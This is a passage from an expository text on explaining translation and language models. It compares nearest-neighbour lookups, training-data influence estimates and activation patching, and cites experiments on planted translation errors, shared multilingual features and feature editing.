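The shorter lists looked more sensible but were not necessarily faithful to the original network. In *talented and terribly charismatic*, for example, the confidence method marked *terribly* as negative. If the original network did treat the word as negative, the confidence method described that network correctly, while the neighbour method described the model that replaced it.

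### Deleting neighbours from the training data

Deleting a state from a datastore takes a moment and leaves the base model as it was. To find out whether a training example shaped the model, a researcher has to delete the example itself and train again. The influence of training example *i* on a test example is the resulting change in loss:

influence = ℓ(test; θ₋ᵢ) − ℓ(test; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters after training on all the data, and θ₋ᵢ for its parameters after training on everything except example *i*. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the output in question. If the probability of *dark* were 0.45 with a certain training sentence and 0.40 without it, the influence of that sentence would be ln(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12. A negative influence would mean the sentence had made *dark* less likely.

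Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, tested nearest neighbours as explanations on two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In the last layer, the label of the nearest training image matched the network's prediction for 99.8 per cent of the digits and 88 per cent of the photographs. For each of 500 test images, they then deleted the nearest 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 training images and retrained the network.

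The prediction changed for at most 1 per cent of the digits. It changed for 19 to 23 per cent of the photographs, but deleting twenty neighbours had no more effect than deleting one. Deleting the images with the highest estimated influence gave similar figures, though the researchers searched for those among only 1,000 training images.

The result for the photographs is probably not evidence that neighbours matter. Training involves chance, so two networks trained on the same data can differ, and Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison in which they deleted random images or none. The average loss on the test photographs also fell after every type of deletion, whereas it should have risen if the deleted images had supported the prediction. The retrained networks may just have been better than the original. The result for the digits is clearer. The nearest neighbour almost always predicted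 the network's decision, but the decision hardly ever depended on that neighbour being in the training data.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested whether different similarity measures meet minimal requirements, without retraining. A measure should rank the training examples differently for a trained network and a random one, since otherwise it doesn't reflect the training. The most similar example should belong to the class that the network predicted. It should also belong to the same subclass as the input. If the network sorts pictures into only two broad groups, a cat's nearest example should still be a cat and not a frog.

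Some of the measures compare hidden states. Others compare gradients, which record how training on an example would adjust each of the model's parameters. Two examples with similar gradients would push the model in the same direction. The table gives average success rates over six collections of images, texts and tables:

| Measure | Sensitive to training | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
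| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Not always | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Estimated influence | Yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The dot product did badly because a few training examples with very long vectors became hubs. Estimated influence failed for the same reason, since its formula is also a type of dot product. Seq2Seq-Vis uses the dot product too, so its lookups are worth repeating with another measure.

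Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients. It scored perfectly on the class tests, but it had an advantage there, because a gradient depends on an example's label as well as its content, whereas a hidden state is computed without the label. The class tests also measure whether an explanation would convince a user. A picture of a dog might have had a large effect on how the network classifies a certain cat, but a measure that correctly reported this would fail the test.

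### Influence in a translation system

In *Analyzing the Use of Influence Functions for Instance-Specific Data Filtering*, Lam, Hasler and Hieber (2022) looked for the training sentences that caused specific translation errors. They hoped a company could respond to a customer's complaint by deleting those sentences and retraining. They used a German-to-English transformer and estimated influence by the cosine similarity of gradients, averaged over five stages of training.

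To know the right answer in advance, they planted errors in the training data. In 60 per cent of the relevant sentences, for example, they changed the translation of *August* to *January* or that of *Deutschland* to *Italy*. After training, they took test sentences with these words and checked how many of the training examples with the highest scores were planted ones. Going by the number of planted sentences they report, a random selection would have scored roughly 0.28 on average. The table shows the share of planted errors among the top 1 per cent:

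| Gradient used for the search | Source word vectors only | All parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Wrong translation minus reference | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Wrong translation minus the same translation with the error corrected | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The simple version of the method was unreliable because a gradient reflects the whole sentence, not just the mistake. Subtracting the gradient of a corrected translation cancels most of what the two gradients share. Neighbour lookup could use the same idea by comparing the states for a wrong and a corrected translation, though someone would have to supply the correction.

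The choice of parameters also changed the type of sentence retrieved. In one example, the system had mistranslated a film's opening date of 25 August as a date in January. Gradients of the source word vectors led to sentences with the planted error, which explain the mistake. Gradients of the output layer led to correct translations of *Januar* as *January*, which also contain *January* but don't explain the mistake.

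In another experiment, the researchers added 176,004 German sentences to the training data, each with itself as its "translation". The system's score dropped from 29.99 to 17.64 BLEU, and it began to copy some of its input. This is convincing evidence that the added sentences caused the change, because they were the only planned difference between the two training runs. When the researchers searched for training examples related to 40 copied test sentences, 99 per cent of the top-ranked tenth were copies too, compared with 37 per cent of the collection searched. The test sentences and the copies retrieved for them had few words in common, so a search for shared words could not have found them.

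Even so, Lam and colleagues could not turn the method into an automatic filter. The scores fell steeply over the first few dozen examples and then levelled off, well before the last of the planted errors. Cutting the list at the largest gap between scores would have removed fewer than five sentences, when there were hundreds or thousands to find. They did not retrain the model without the sentences they had found, so it is unknown whether doing so would have repaired the translations.

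### Similarity and influence in language models

Retraining is even less practical for large language models. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) observes that rigorously checking an influence method requires retraining without individual examples, but that researchers often test whether the method helps with a practical task instead. A compromise is to train many models on random subsets of the data and check whether the influence scores predict how their outputs differ.

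Comparisons between similarity and influence have so far given conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites some benchmarks on which BM25, a search formula based on shared words, beat gradient-based methods, and others on which it lost. It also cites work on text classification in which simple similarity did as well as estimated influence. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) summarises several studies that found influence estimates unstable and inaccurate for larger networks. If a neighbour list disagrees with a list of influential sentences, either one may be wrong.

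Some recent papers distinguish similarity from causation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model that retrieves the training texts whose representations are most similar to its output's, and states that this shows similarity, not causation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods based on gradients, hidden states, separate text vectors and shared words. It assumes that training on similar examples is more likely to lower the loss than training on unrelated ones, which is reasonable generally but may fail in a particular case.

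It may be possible to design vectors for which closeness indicates influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trains a separate encoder for this purpose and scores influence by the dot product of two vectors. The method worked well for fine-tuning, a later stage of training and the only one on which its developers tested it. A translation model's hidden states have had no such training, so there is less reason to expect their neighbours to be the influential examples.

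### Replacing a hidden state

Activation patching tests what a hidden state contributes by replacing it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state must contain something that affects it.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used this to test whether language models have concepts that do not depend on a language. They gave Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, five examples of translated words followed by a new word to translate. One input might ask for the German word for *book* in Italian, and the other for the French word for *lemon* in Chinese. They copied the state of the last token from the first input into the second, one layer at a time:

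| Layer of the replacement | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | *Lemon* in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | *Lemon* in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | *Book* in Italian |

Replacing the state in an early layer made no difference. In the middle layers, the copied state changed the output language but not the meaning, and in later layers it changed both. The model seems to determine the output language before it determines the word.

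Because of this pattern, what a plot shows depends on which layer the states come from. States from layer 14 would probably group by output language, with little sign of the word being translated, while states from layer 20 would reflect both the language and the word. Two researchers who plotted different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Next, Dumas and colleagues replaced the state of the word to be translated, in a given layer and all the layers after it. When they copied in the state for *book* in place of *lemon*, starting at any layer up to 15, the model wrote *book* in Chinese, so the meaning had moved without the Italian. However, a model with a separate translation routine for every language pair could also produce this result, so they needed a test to distinguish the two explanations.

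They averaged the states for *book* from five inputs, whose source languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average. This raised the probability of the correct Chinese word, whereas the average should have been a useless mixture if each language had its own version of the concept. Averaging over several inputs with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the improvement did not come just from smoothing out differences between the examples. Five other models, one with 70 billion parameters, showed the same improvement.

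An example with invented numbers shows how such a model might look in a plot. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the language. *Book* is at (4, 3) in German and (4, −1) in Spanish, and *lemon* is at (2, 3) in German and (2, −1) in Spanish. Averaging the two languages gives (4, 1) for *book* and (2, 1) for *lemon*, so the concepts remain distinct. But German *book* is at distance 2 from German *lemon* and 4 from Spanish *book*. A neighbour lookup would therefore return German *lemon* before the correct translation, and a plot would show one cluster for each language.

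Hidden states in separate clusters can therefore still represent a shared concept, as long as the later layers can use one part of the state and ignore the other. This may be why Escolano and colleagues' Turkish and English sentences formed separate clusters even though the English decoder could translate from both.

The experiments covered simple concepts, mostly things that can appear in a picture. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words tied to one language, such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The result also does not show whether the shared concept is equally close to all languages. Earlier work had found that the middle layers of such models lean towards English words, and an average would still work if the models converted every language into something like English.

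### Changing features that languages share

Other researchers change only part of a hidden state, by strengthening, weakening or swapping the features that a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool finds in it. Anthropic's researchers asked the language model Claude for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese (*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, 2025). In all three languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active and activated a feature for largeness, which Claude then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

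In the accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers edited these features to replace a request for an opposite with one for a synonym, *small* with *hot*, or one language with another, and the output changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that the model uses the features. But some of the changes worked only when the new features were about four times as active as usual, so the features probably capture only part of what the model normally does.

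*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds a similar division in models its researchers could study in full. The inner layers share representations across languages, and the later layers turn those representations into a particular language. The researchers could change the output language by intervening on a small set of features.

Models seem to share grammatical features across languages too. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) looks for features of number, gender and tense in two language models with 8 billion parameters each. After the researchers removed only the features that several languages shared, the accuracy of classifiers that read these properties from the hidden states fell almost to chance in every language. They also used the features to make precise changes to translations. One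 error in the *dunkel* sentence was translating the plural *Reisen* as *journey*, and an engineer could in principle test whether a missing plural feature caused it.

These experiments support the idea behind the interlingua plots better than the plots did. They show that several models can take a meaning from one language and express it in another, and that the shared part of the hidden state affects what the models write. But the experiments also count against the strong version of the interlingua claim, because the hidden states contain information about the output language, sometimes before they contain the meaning.

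However, they all tested large language models, mostly on single words or simple grammatical properties, and none tried to explain a natural translation error. Patching would suit the *dunkel* case well. An engineer could find a sentence in which the system translated *dunkel* correctly and copy that encoder state into the faulty run. If *dark* then appeared, the original state had lacked something the decoder needed, however sensible its neighbours looked. If the translation stayed the same, the engineer would have to check that the copied state could work in a new sentence, for instance by inserting it into a third sentence in place of *hell* ("bright") and seeing whether the translation changed to *dark*.
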